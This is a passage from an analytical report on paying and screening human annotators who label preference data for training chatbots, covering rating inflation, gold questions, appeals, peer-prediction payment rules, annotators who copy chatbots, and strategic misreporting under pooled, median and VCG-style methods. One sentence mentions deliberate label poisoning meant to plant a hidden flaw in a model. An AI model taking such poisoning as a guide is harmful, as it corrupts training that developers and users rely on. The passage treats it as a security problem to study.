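On that market, the share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. The average rating increased from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Filippas and colleagues found strong evidence that employers had lowered their standards, though workers may also have improved.

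For a time, the platform also asked employers for a private rating that neither workers nor future employers could see. Average private ratings fell while public ratings for the same jobs rose. Of the employers who privately said they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% publicly gave four or more stars. Ratings also rose among employers whose reviews called the work "terrible", from an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 to 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues estimate that inflation accounts for more than half of the six-year rise in ratings.

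Their explanation is that employers dislike harming a worker or fear the worker's reaction. As high ratings become normal, a mediocre one does more damage, so employers become even more reluctant to give it. After ten months, the platform began publishing averages of the private ratings, grouped so that workers usually couldn't tell who had given which score. Private ratings started to rise immediately, although the written comments changed little. Because workers usually couldn't identify an employer to retaliate against, employers probably gave higher ratings to avoid hurting workers' prospects.

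Human reviewers' ratings are most honest when nothing depends on them, but a score with no consequences gives nobody an incentive. *Boomerang* proposes making ratings affect the people who give them. For instance, if a high rating gives a worker early access to the same requester's next task, a requester who rates too generously is more likely to get poor work again.

A more direct remedy in preference labelling is to base the score on gold questions and repeated pairs, so that a reviewer's sympathy for an annotator doesn't affect it. The pass rate can still rise if annotators learn to recognise the questions or share the answers, so the requester should replace the questions regularly. The requester can also give each new set to a small group of well-paid annotators whom it trusts to be careful. If everyone else's pass rate rises on old questions but not on new ones, they have probably learned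 the questions rather than become more careful.

### Removal and appeals in practice

Developers have published less about their annotators since InstructGPT. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found details of how OpenAI hired and screened the 40 contractors for that project, but none for GPT-4 and follow-up work. Most public information about recent practice comes from workers, leaked documents and complaints.

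Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) reports that the agencies managing OpenAI's contractors audit them for AI-assisted shortcuts. Like checks for careless labels, these audits can flag many innocent people if few contractors cheat, even when the detector is fairly accurate.

Vendors can also collect evidence of how someone works. According to Bot Mutiny, noyb's complaints describe up to 19 trackers on Outlier, some of which record keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab, a research collective in Paris, found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of an entire work session. Such a recording could expose someone who clicks through long answers in two seconds, or show that an accused annotator had spent several minutes on each pair. But an annotator who knows the software is timing them can wait before clicking.

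Annotators need to know what is in their record to dispute it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* lists unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among data workers' problems. The complaints against Outlier also allege that it did not answer requests for personal data, according to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026). Noyb has asked regulators to fine Scale and to examine how the platform assigns tasks. That examination could matter even to annotators who are never formally removed, because they lose work if they stop receiving tasks.

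Requesters may also have a reason to judge annotators unfairly. Zhang and van der Schaar point out that requesters who pay after the work is done can save money by falsely claiming that it was bad. Their model avoids this by having requesters pay in advance. Requesters who withhold pay for failed checks could remove the temptation by putting the money into a bonus fund for other annotators. They should also pay for any work they use, even if they don't rehire the annotator.

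An appeal should involve more than reviewing the same score again. Besides hearing evidence about factual answers, the requester could show the annotator the failed checks and give them a new set of questions. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide disputes about taste. Most of the workers in 凤凰网's feature asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation, which suggests that many annotators won't appeal without some protection. Automatically retesting annotators before removing them would help those who are afraid to appeal.

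Retesting need not be expensive. In the example with 1,000 annotators, the first test flags 140 people. Retesting each of them with 17 repeated pairs would cost about $99 a person, or roughly $13,900 in total, which is $14 for every annotator in the pool. If the checks are as strong as Liu and colleagues assume, retesting would reduce the number of careful people wrongly removed from 45 to about two.

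## Paying annotators for agreement with one another

A requester that already collects two labels for each pair could pay annotators according to how often their labels match. Payment rules that compare people's reports with one another, instead of with a known answer, are called peer prediction. They need no expert or gold questions, which makes them attractive for matters of taste. But annotators can also agree without reading anything, so a payment rule has to make that unprofitable.

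### Why matching alone is not enough

Suppose the requester pays $10 whenever an annotator's label matches a randomly chosen peer's, and 73% of careful people prefer the long answer about ibuprofen. An annotator who prefers the short answer, and knows most people don't, can expect $2.70 for an honest label and $7.30 for a false one.

Annotators would earn even more if they all clicked the first answer on every pair without reading. They would always match and earn $10 each time. Careful annotators match on only 61% of pairs like this one, so they earn $6.10 on average.

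Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a correction for jobs such as flagging objectionable images, where each person does many similar tasks. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. Record 1 if the annotator and a peer gave the same label to a pair they both judged, and 0 if they didn't.
2. Take another pair that only the annotator judged and one that only the peer judged. Record 1 if those two labels match, and 0 if they don't.
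3. Subtract the second number from the first, and pay in proportion to the result.

Labels on unrelated pairs can match only through habit or luck, so the second step estimates how often the two annotators would have agreed anyway.

For example, suppose the requester shuffles the two answers in each pair and shows everyone the same order. Each careful person has a 70% chance of preferring the more popular answer. Two careful people both choose it 49% of the time and both choose the other one 9% of the time, so they agree on 58% of shared pairs. On different pairs, their labels ("first" or "second") match half the time. The average scores are:

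| Annotator and peer | Match on a shared pair | Match on different pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 58% | 50% | 0.08 |
| One or both choose at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Both always click the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Both always pick the longer answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The correction removes the reward for always choosing the first answer, but annotators who always choose the longer answer still earn six times as much as those who read the answers. The longer answer changes position from pair to pair, so their labels look like a shared judgement.

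Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that careful, honest work is an equilibrium in their model, so nobody can gain by being the only one to do something else. No other equilibrium pays better. But the model assumes that someone who makes no effort can only guess, when they could instead rely on a cue such as the length of a response.

Even a minority can make such a cue profitable. Suppose the longer answer is the popular one on exactly half of the pairs, so that length reveals nothing about quality. If a share s of annotators pick the longer answer and the rest are careful, the average scores are:

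careful annotator: 0.08 × (1 − s)

annotator who picks the longer answer: 0.5 × s

The shortcut pays more once s exceeds about 14%, even before counting the effort it saves. If the longer answer is the popular one on more than 70% of pairs, the shortcut pays more even when everyone else is careful.

Dasgupta and Ghosh also consider adding trusted annotators, who are honest and right more often than not. If there is any chance that a trusted annotator has judged the same task, careful work is essentially the only equilibrium in their model. A small chance is not enough when annotators can take a shortcut. A requester could instead score everyone only against a small, well-paid group that it trusts to be careful. That would remove the reward for matching others who take the shortcut, but annotators could still earn rewards by following a cue that predicts the trusted group's choices.

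The score is also a weak signal of effort. Two careful people agree only 8 percentage points more often than chance, which corresponds to a signal strength of c = 0.16. Distinguishing full care from half care would take about 1,660 shared pairs. If careful reading costs $5 a label, the requester must pay at least $62.50 per point of score to make careful reading worthwhile. Over 100 pairs, a careful annotator would earn about $500 from the score on average, but luck would typically move the total by more than $300.

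Honest people with unusual tastes do badly too. A careful annotator whose preferences are unrelated to everyone else's will score 0 on average, the same as someone who flips a coin.

### A payment rule built for comparisons

Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule treats tasks as independent and alike. But comparisons between several answers to the same prompt are linked, because people who prefer A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C. In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) designed a payment rule that uses this link.

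Suppose an annotator says that answer A about ibuprofen is better than answer B. The requester finds two peers who compared each of these answers with a third, C:

- The annotator gains a point if the first peer preferred C to B, and loses one if that peer preferred B.
- The annotator loses a point if the second peer preferred C to A, and gains one if that peer preferred A.

If the annotator had preferred B to A, the gains and losses would be reversed. The idea is that someone who finds A better than B has evidence that A is strong and B is weak, so they should expect C to do better against B than against A.

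For example, suppose a reward model's scores for A, C and B are 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 62% of people prefer C to B and 38% prefer C to A. An annotator who says A is better than B then earns 0.49 points on average, and one who says the opposite loses 0.49. Since 73% of careful annotators prefer A to B, they earn about 0.23 points on average for this comparison.

Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. If everyone ignores the answers and clicks at random or always picks the first one, the average payment is zero. If everyone reports the opposite of what they think, they earn as much as honest annotators, because the payment depends only on how the labels relate to one another. Most annotators are unlikely to coordinate well enough to do this.

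#### What the rule assumes

The proof requires preferences to be strongly transitive. If most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, then the majority for A over C must be larger than either of those majorities. Bradley-Terry preferences have this property. The requester must also collect the right comparisons, which can mean up to six times as many as it planned.

A more demanding assumption is that annotators are alike. Each one has to treat their own preference as a clue to what others prefer. An annotator who likes short answers but knows that most people like long ones can earn more by claiming to prefer the long ones. Chen, Feng and Yu consider the assumption reasonable for judging the quality of a language model's answers, but less so for polarised subjects such as politics.

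Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, run into a similar problem when they use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. They say the biggest barrier to practical use is the assumption that all participants start with the same beliefs. They prove that honest answers can be approximately the best choice even when beliefs differ, if the pool of participants is large and diverse enough. That would be some reassurance for a requester with thousands of annotators, but the proof is for a different payment rule, which rewards an answer for helping an expert predict other answers.

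The shortcut problem also remains. Chen, Feng and Yu's proof assumes that an annotator's report depends only on their own preference, so it doesn't cover strategies based on length. If everyone picks the longer answer, their labels form a perfectly consistent ranking. Averaged over the three possible comparisons of A, B and C, they earn 0.67 points each, compared with about 0.11 for careful annotators.

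#### Tests on sushi rankings

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the rule on an existing dataset in which people ranked ten kinds of sushi. They chose 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had spent more than 300 seconds on the task and had mostly grown up in the same part of Japan, so that the group would roughly fit the model's assumptions. The researchers turned the rankings into comparisons and calculated what each person would have earned over 100 random draws.

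More than 75% of the women would have received a positive payment. When the researchers replaced everyone's choices with random ones, only about half would have. Replacing just one person's choices with random ones also tended to lower that person's pay.

These results show that the rule can distinguish real preferences from noise. But nobody in the dataset was working for these payments, so the results can't show whether the rule makes people more careful. The comparison was also with random choice, which is the easiest kind of carelessness to penalise. Almost a quarter of these apparently careful people would have received a zero or negative payment, even after averaging over 100 draws.

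### Adding effort to the model

The annotators in *Carrot and Stick* already know which answer they prefer and decide only whether to report it honestly. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan (2025) also let annotators choose how much effort to make. They use a principal-agent model, in which one party (here, the requester) sets the terms and others do the work. The model mirrors the assumptions that developers make when they train a reward model.

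They propose three properties for a good payment rule:

- **Uninformed equilibrium incompatibility** is aimed at the case where everyone labels without reading, which should not be a stable outcome.
- **ω-Bayes-Nash incentive compatibility** is a version of the usual requirement that honest reporting should be the best response to other people's honest reporting.
- **Effort competitiveness** concerns whether careful work can hold its own against cheaper strategies.

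Plain agreement pay fails the first test, because annotators who all click the first answer have no reason to stop. Manyika and colleagues propose a rule called Acyclic Peer Agreement and hope to prove it has all three properties, but for now it is best seen as a research programme. The properties are still a useful checklist, because a rule can reward honesty among people who have read the answers without giving anyone a reason to read them.

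### When average pay is not what matters

A rule that gives honest work the highest average score is enough to encourage honest work from annotators who value every extra point equally, but many don't. If the requester pays a fixed bonus for scores above a cut-off, or rehires only people who reach a minimum score, annotators care about their chance of reaching that level.

*Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can undo the incentive to be honest. In one example, two people label the same two pairs. For each pair, an annotator again gains a point if the two people's labels on that pair match and loses a point if their labels match across pairs. The average of the two scores ranges from −1 to 1. An annotator gets −1 only if they label the two pairs differently and disagree with the peer on both.

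With the earlier 70% figure, a careful annotator scores 0.08 on average but has a 9% chance of scoring −1. An annotator who always picks the first option scores exactly 0. If the requester drops anyone who scores −1, the safest choice for an annotator is to always pick the first option without reading.

Zhang, Pennock and colleagues therefore ask for a stronger guarantee, called stochastic dominance. Whatever score the annotator needs, honest reporting should give them at least as good a chance of reaching it as any other strategy. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score to a lower one, including people who dislike risk.

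One way to make honesty best for everyone is to turn the score into a lottery for a fixed prize, so that only the chance of winning matters. A score of 0.08 on the scale from −1 to 1 becomes a 54% chance of winning, and a score of 0 becomes a 50% chance. But a single draw gives almost no information about how careful someone was. Splitting the work into K groups, with a lottery for each, makes the result √K times as sensitive to effort.

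Their own rule, enforced agreement, avoids the lottery. The requester decides in advance how many labels of each kind to count, such as 50 "first" and 50 "second". If an annotator submits 70 "first" and 30 "second", the requester changes 20 randomly chosen "first" labels to "second" before scoring, and then pays for plain agreement. Overusing one label no longer helps, because the requester flips the excess at random. The guarantee holds when there are only two labels and people's honest labels tend to agree.

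In simulations with 50 workers and 500 tasks, a fixed bonus based on enforced agreement achieved a given level of effort more cheaply than any linear payment the researchers tested, and its advantage grew with the target effort. This seems to conflict with the earlier case for linear contracts, but these workers didn't mind risk and the requester couldn't make pay negative. Under those conditions, a bonus has the advantage of paying little to people who do badly.

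Enforced agreement doesn't stop annotators from always picking the longer answer. When the order of the answers is shuffled, they already choose the first one about half the time, so there are almost no labels to flip.

#### When plain agreement works after all

In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (November 2026), Chen, Feng and colleagues find that comparisons may not need a correction. Annotators rank several answers. For each pair of answers, the requester adds a point to an annotator's score if a peer put the pair in the same order and subtracts a point if the peer put it in the opposite order. If two annotators rank three answers and disagree about one pair, each gets 2 − 1 = 1 point.

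This works if the annotator has no better clue to other people's preferences than their own reading. In the 70% example, someone who prefers A can expect a careful peer to choose A 58% of the time and B 42%, so the honest answer earns more on average. The paper proves that this holds under several standard ranking models, even if some annotators are less accurate than others.

It also proves that honest ranking gives the best chance of reaching any given score. Repeatedly swapping neighbouring answers that are in the wrong order turns any dishonest ranking into the honest one, and no swap lowers the annotator's chance of reaching that score.

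The proof still considers only one annotator deviating while everyone else is honest. If all annotators submit the same fixed ranking, they also agree perfectly. The researchers suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers shown to each annotator, so that annotators can't coordinate by picking the first answer or one with a particular phrase. They could still coordinate on length if long answers stayed long after rephrasing. The requester could cut every answer to the same length, but it would then be collecting opinions on answers the chatbot didn't write.

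### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Asking an AI model which answer is better is a less crude shortcut than judging by length. If two annotators use the same model and their labels match 95% of the time, they score about 0.45 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, compared with 0.08 for careful annotators. The first annotator to use a model can also gain. If the model picks the popular answer on 80% of pairs, its choice will match a careful peer's 62% of the time, which gives a score of 0.12.

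Estimates of how often people do this depend heavily on what researchers count. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had paid online workers for written answers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. They also cite a 2025 study in which 34% of participants on Prolific, the recruitment site used in the gold-question experiment, said they used AI for open-ended questions. Nine of the researchers admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the 2026 paper's survey.

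*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) takes a more direct approach. It surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers and also matched 712,930 submissions from 408 weekly ChatGPT users with the chat histories those users had donated. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came disproportionately from a few workers, and researchers routinely approved them.

These results are compatible, because if a third of workers used a chatbot for 3% of their submissions, only 1% of all submissions would involve AI. The linked histories are the better evidence of how much data is affected, although they miss other chatbots, and people who hide their AI use may be less willing to donate a history. The finding that a few workers are responsible for much of the AI use means requesters can reduce it more effectively by removing individuals.

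Neither study measured preference labels. A label might take seven minutes to produce by reading and a few seconds with a chatbot, so annotators could be more tempted to use one than people answering a short survey. Paying annotators for agreement would increase that temptation.

AI use is also harder to detect in labels. The researchers in the survey most often noticed it from the writing style, which a label doesn't have, or from unusually fast work. Fast work is a reason to look more closely, whether or not AI is involved.

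### Discounting what a model would have said

In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) have the requester label the pairs with a model too. The requester then groups the pairs by the model's choice and calculates the score separately within each group. If the model chose the first answer on every pair in a group, two annotators who copied it will match on every shared pair. They will also match whenever one's label on a pair is compared with the other's label on a different pair, so they score 0. Careful annotators still score above 0 if they agree for reasons the model's choice doesn't capture.

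The next table extends the 70% example, assuming that annotators who copy get exactly the same choices as the requester:

| How often the model picks the popular answer | Copying, ordinary score against a careful peer | Careful work, discounted score | Copying, discounted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The discount removes the reward for copying, but also part of the reward for careful work. As models get better at predicting what most people prefer, the discount leaves less of the agreement between careful people to pay for. In the last row it leaves none, although by then the requester has little reason to pay people just to find out which answer is more popular.

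The same method should work for any shortcut that the requester can observe. If the requester sorts pairs by which answer is longer, people who always pick the longer one score 0. In the earlier case where length was unrelated to quality, careful people would still score 0.08. But the requester has to think of the shortcut first, and sorting by several shortcuts at once leaves fewer pairs in each group.

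#### How well it identified simulated cheaters

Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of language-model answers. Two ordinary labellers and two experts, all recruited through Prolific, had judged each one. The researchers replaced some of these people with simulated cheaters, who either copied GPT-4, chose at random, or gave the most common label 90% of the time.

They measured how often a method gave a real labeller a higher score than a cheater, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The discounted score averaged 0.85, and the best of the four other methods reached 0.70. In the tenth of cheater mixes where each method did worst, the discounted score was still about 0.77, while the others were below 0.5, which would make a requester more likely to suspect the honest person than the cheater.

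But 0.85 means that a cheater still outscores a real labeller about 15% of the time. Some of those labellers may have been careless or had difficult pairs. A low score is therefore a reason to retest someone, not proof that they used AI. Older methods often did better when all the cheaters labelled randomly or with a bias rather than copying a model.

The method works best when the requester uses the same model as the cheaters, but the requester may not know which models its annotators use. When the models differed, the copied labels often still had much in common with human labels after the discount. The researchers also tested only older models, such as GPT-4. Current models may resemble people more closely, which would make the discount less effective.

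Annotators can also combine their own judgement with a chatbot's, for example by reading both answers and letting the chatbot settle the close calls. The theory covers people who copy a model on some pairs and work honestly on the rest, but it needs much stronger assumptions to cover people who blend the model's answer with their own judgement. The researchers found that those assumptions failed in their tests. They conclude that catching such people may require checking many labels against verified answers, which is the expense that peer prediction is supposed to avoid.

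## Annotators who want to change what the model learns

Most of the bad labels considered so far come from annotators who want to save effort. An annotator can also read both answers carefully and choose the one they think is worse, to pull the model towards their own view. Economists call this strategic misreporting. For example, someone who thinks chatbots are too free with medical advice might find a detailed answer about ibuprofen slightly better but choose a short one that sends the user to a pharmacist, hoping to make the chatbot more cautious in general.

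### Why bonuses and reputation scores miss it

Annotators who want to change what the model learns are already making an effort, so a bonus for effort gives them no reason to label honestly. The bonus may even help them, since careful readers are better at spotting the pairs worth lying about. They also pass self-consistency checks if they give the same false label both times they see a pair.

Gold questions can detect a lie only if they cover the topic the annotator lies about. Suppose that topic makes up 5% of the work, and the gold questions cover every topic in proportion. Under the earlier linear contract for c = 0.98, the annotator fails about one extra check per batch of 20 and loses 37 cents. After 100 checks, their reputation score would be about 0.92, compared with 0.98 for an honest, careful annotator and 0.70 for someone who skims half the pairs.

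They can probably avoid even that loss, because good gold questions have nearly certain answers and the lies most useful to these annotators are about contested questions. The master vehicle in SPAD can compare a malicious car's report with the raw scan, but a preference label contains no evidence that the annotator really preferred the other answer. Deliberate poisoning, in which someone supplies false labels to damage a model or plant a hidden flaw, is a security problem that better pay is unlikely to solve.

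### Averages and medians

Suppose three people label answers to medical questions, and the requester infers from each person's labels how cautious they want the chatbot to be, from 0 to 1. They prefer 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the requester sets the chatbot to the average, 0.40. The third person can appear to want 1.0 by always choosing the more cautious answer. The average then becomes (0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0)/3, or about 0.53, much closer to the 0.6 that person actually wants.

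The other two can do the same. If everyone keeps adjusting, the reports settle at 0, 0.2 and 1.0. The average is back at 0.40 because the example is symmetrical, but all three reports are now false, and the requester has learned little about what anyone wants.

Taking the median removes the incentive to exaggerate. The median of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0 is still 0.4, so the third person gains nothing by overstating their preference, and reporting less than 0.4 would move the median further from what they want. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) makes the same argument about ratings out of 10, drawing on a 1980 result by Moulin. The argument holds as long as each person's only aim is to bring the median closer to their own preference.

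The median is resistant to exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far the outer reports are from the middle. The result would still be 0.4 if the third person sincerely wanted 1.0.

### From settings to pairs of answers

An annotator can exaggerate less with a single preference label than with a numerical score, because they can only pick one of two answers. But someone who would honestly choose the more cautious answer 60% of the time can still exaggerate by choosing it every time.

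Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that this kind of uncertainty matters. In their model, if every annotator is certain which answer they prefer in each pair, ordinary training on pooled labels becomes strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. Each label is then a vote on one pair, and a false vote only moves the model's choice on that pair away from the answer the annotator prefers. The result assumes that the finished model faces pairs like those in the training data and picks each answer about as often as the annotators did.

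Reinforcement learning usually pushes a chatbot hard towards the answers with the highest scores, and an annotator can then gain by lying about a third answer. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that ordinary reward modelling combines conflicting preferences much like the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

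Suppose three annotators prefer B to A to C, two prefer A to B to C, and all five compare every pair. B wins 8 of its 10 comparisons and A wins 7, so B gets the highest score. If the two who favour A falsely say that C is better than B, B wins only 6 comparisons and A comes first.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that many developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority vote, which is the two-option version of a median. In this example the lie then fails, because B still beats both A and C by three votes to two. However, the requester has to buy several labels for each pair and loses the size of the majority, so a 73–27 split looks the same as a unanimous choice.

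### How much harm one person can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who care about the finished model. An answer's value to a labeller is the sum of its features, such as accuracy and warmth, weighted by how much that labeller cares about each. The developer wants the model that gives the labellers the most value on average.

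The researchers prove that one strategic labeller can make an existing method do almost arbitrarily badly. Here is a simplified version of their example, with five labellers:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the four honest labellers together | 1 | 0 |
| True value to the strategic labeller | 0 | 0.01 |
| Value the strategic labeller claims | 0 | 2 |

Answer B contains a trace of something the strategic labeller likes, along with green headings, which nobody cares about. The method limits how strongly anyone can claim to value a feature, and B has so little of what the labeller likes that exaggerating their real interest wouldn't get B chosen. Instead, they label as though they loved green headings. The method then picks B, and the group gets a total value of 0.01 instead of 1. Shrinking the 0.01 brings the loss as close to total as you like.

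The proof covers one method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, which adds up cautious estimates of everyone's preferences. The researchers also show that a labeller can manipulate MaxMin-RLHF, a method designed to protect the worst-off person. The extreme loss depends on the honest labellers having weak preferences. If all four valued accuracy as strongly as the method allowed, one person's claims about headings could not outweigh them.

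### Why a strategyproof method can do badly too

A developer might respond by using only methods that never let labellers gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any such method gives the labellers at most 1/k of the value they would get from the best model, where k is the number of labellers.

The proof treats training as an election in which each answer is a candidate. Each labeller values their first choice at 1, their second at almost 1 and the rest at almost 0. A strategyproof training method would also be a strategyproof voting rule. According to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a result from the 1970s, any such rule with three or more possible winners must always pick the same voter's favourite among them.

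Suppose there are ten labellers and the method always follows the first, who slightly prefers A to B. The other nine like B best and see almost no value in A. The method picks A, which is worth about 1 in total, although B is worth almost 10. The theorem doesn't rule out a method that only ever chooses between two fixed answers, but that method does even worse when everyone wants a third answer.

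Choosing a labeller at random doesn't help in the worst case. If all ten have different favourites but share the same second choice, that second choice is worth almost 10 in total. A randomly chosen labeller will instead pick their own favourite, which is worth about 1.

"Worst case" means that at least one arrangement of preferences produces this loss, however rare that arrangement may be. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the random-labeller rule on real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the last from 2,387 annotators. In theory the rule can lose almost all of the possible value, but the loss was limited in these four datasets because the damaging pattern did not arise. Some of the 2,387 annotators still did worse than they would have if the model had chosen at random, as some also did under ordinary pooled training.

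### A median of estimated preferences

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is only approximately strategyproof, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is here the set of preferences that makes a person's labels most probable. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate each labeller's preferences from their own labels.
2. Work out a range of plausible values around each estimate.
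3. Take the median across labellers, one feature at a time, for every combination of plausible values.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

The most that a labeller can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels from each person. Collecting four times as many labels from each person therefore halves this maximum gain. The labels also have to cover the full range of behaviour the model could learn, because a liar might push it in any direction.

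The requester needs to know who produced each label and needs enough labels from each person to estimate that person's preferences separately. It doesn't need correct answers or payments. But part of the method's error grows in proportion to k√(d/n). To keep that part from growing when the number of labellers doubles, the requester needs four times as many labels from each, or eight times as many in total.

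The guarantee also assumes that the developer can adjust each feature of the model independently. That seems doubtful for features such as length and detail, since detailed answers tend to be long.

Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method approaches the best model as labellers and labels are added. Their proof assumes the median preference approaches the average, but it doesn't when preferences are lopsided. Suppose 60% of people value long answers at −1 and 40% value them at +4. The average is +1, but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. The method would then choose short answers, although long ones would give people more value in total.

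### Weights that follow accuracy

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, keep the average but give more weight to annotators with better records. In each round, annotators state the probability that one answer is better than the other. The developer releases the updated model and learns from customers' use which answer they actually preferred. It then updates each annotator's weight:

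new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α sets how quickly the weights respond. Suppose an annotator believes there is a 73% chance that customers will prefer answer A. Reporting 0.73 gives an expected squared error of 0.197, and reporting 1 gives 0.27. With α at 0.2, someone who exaggerates like this for 100 rounds ends up with about a fifth of the weight of an honest annotator who is equally well informed.

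Hao and Duan prove that honest reports are best for anyone who wants as much weight as possible over time. But an annotator who wants to change what the model learns may want weight only to influence particular topics. They could report honestly on programming and poetry for months, then misreport on the medical questions they care about and accept losing some of the weight they had built up. The requester could limit this by keeping a separate weight for each topic.

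The different aim also explains why Hao and Duan find that the median fails. In their model, each annotator wants their own report to be the median, so everyone has a reason to report the same number, even if they don't believe it. In the three-person example, the person who prefers 0.6 would report 0.4 to have a chance of being chosen, even though doing so wouldn't change the result.

This is difficult in practice because the requester has to observe customers' preferences for every pair, which would already give it a label for each one and leave it with less need for annotators. It could instead collect customers' choices on a small sample and use those to set the weights. Annotators would then be predicting what customers want, so someone who honestly reported their own unusual taste would lose influence.

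Hao and Duan's simulations used randomly generated preferences. The weights correctly ranked five simulated annotators by accuracy, but the results can't show how people would respond. The method also takes time, since 100 weekly rounds last nearly two years.

### Charging for influence

The participants in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) are groups that will use the finished model, such as hospitals in one city or departments in one company. Each group reports its preferences and its size. The developer trains one model for all of them and charges each group for the loss its participation causes the others. This charge is a version of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment.

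In the three-person example, suppose each person loses $100 times the square of the distance between the model's setting and the one they prefer. Without the third person, the average would be 0.3 and the other two would lose $2 in total.

| What the third person reports | Model's setting | Their own loss | Loss to the other two | Charge | Own loss plus charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.40 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 | $6.00 |
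| 1.0 | 0.53 | $0.44 | $12.89 | $10.89 | $11.33 |

Without the charge, exaggerating saves the third person $3.56. With it, they are $5.33 worse off.

Paid annotators would be unlikely to agree to pay to work, but the requester could deduct the charge from a fixed fee. The fixed fee doesn't change any annotator's best report.

The information needed is much harder to get. The requester has to know each participant's full reported preferences and be able to express them in money. It also has to know what the model would have been like without each participant, which takes an extra training run for each. That might be feasible for five hospitals, but not for 1,000 annotators.

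Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. The developer can compare the final model with versions saved during training, but this weakens the guarantee of honesty. Or it can stop the extra runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may mean paying a group instead of charging it.

They tested the charges on 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Without charges, a group gained by overstating its size or understating how much it shared the other group's preferences. With charges, honest reports gave the best result in every case shown. The groups were simulated. The developer chose from a limited set of blended models, so the comparisons took much less computation than full training runs.

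### How likely the motive is

Most paid annotators have little to gain from misreporting their preferences. If 1,000 people's preferences count equally, one person who reports 1.0 instead of a true 0.6 changes the average by 0.0004. If five pharmacists label all the questions about drugs, the same lie by one of them changes the average by 0.08. The requester therefore has most reason to worry about small groups of experts, who are also the people most likely to have strong views on their subject.

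Annotators also need to know what they are influencing. According to 凤凰网, nobody told Katya what her first project was for or who the client was. Conitzer and colleagues note that people have less reason to vote strategically if they don't know how others will vote or how the votes will be combined, but warn against relying on that ignorance. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels.

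Some annotators have a personal stake in what the model learns. The Star describes professionals who are paid to teach their own jobs to AI models, and they might prefer the models to learn slowly. Katya blamed ChatGPT for the loss of her previous job and found the idea of training a model to do it depressing. But she enjoyed the work once she started, and nothing in the feature suggests that she sabotaged the training. Cox documented misconduct among OpenAI's contractors, but they were using AI to do their work, which saves effort and has no obvious political or professional aim.

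Studies of other labelling tasks show that people's views can affect their labels. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), workers looked for misogynistic hate speech in tweets. In the first phase, left-leaning workers marked an average of 29% of tweets as hate speech, and right-leaning workers marked 42%. In the second phase, the figures were 45% and 68%. The workers may have seen the tweets differently, so the gap is not evidence that anyone lied.

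*In Crowd Veritas* (2025) found no evidence that workers favoured their own side, or that their political affiliation affected how truthful they judged politicians' statements to be. That is mildly reassuring, but the workers may not have been familiar with some of the parties, and so would have had little reason to take sides.

Many annotators may not have a firm view to promote. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's judgement of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The inconsistency also leaned in particular directions, so a requester that sees labels drifting one way should consider confusion and shared habits before suspecting a campaign.

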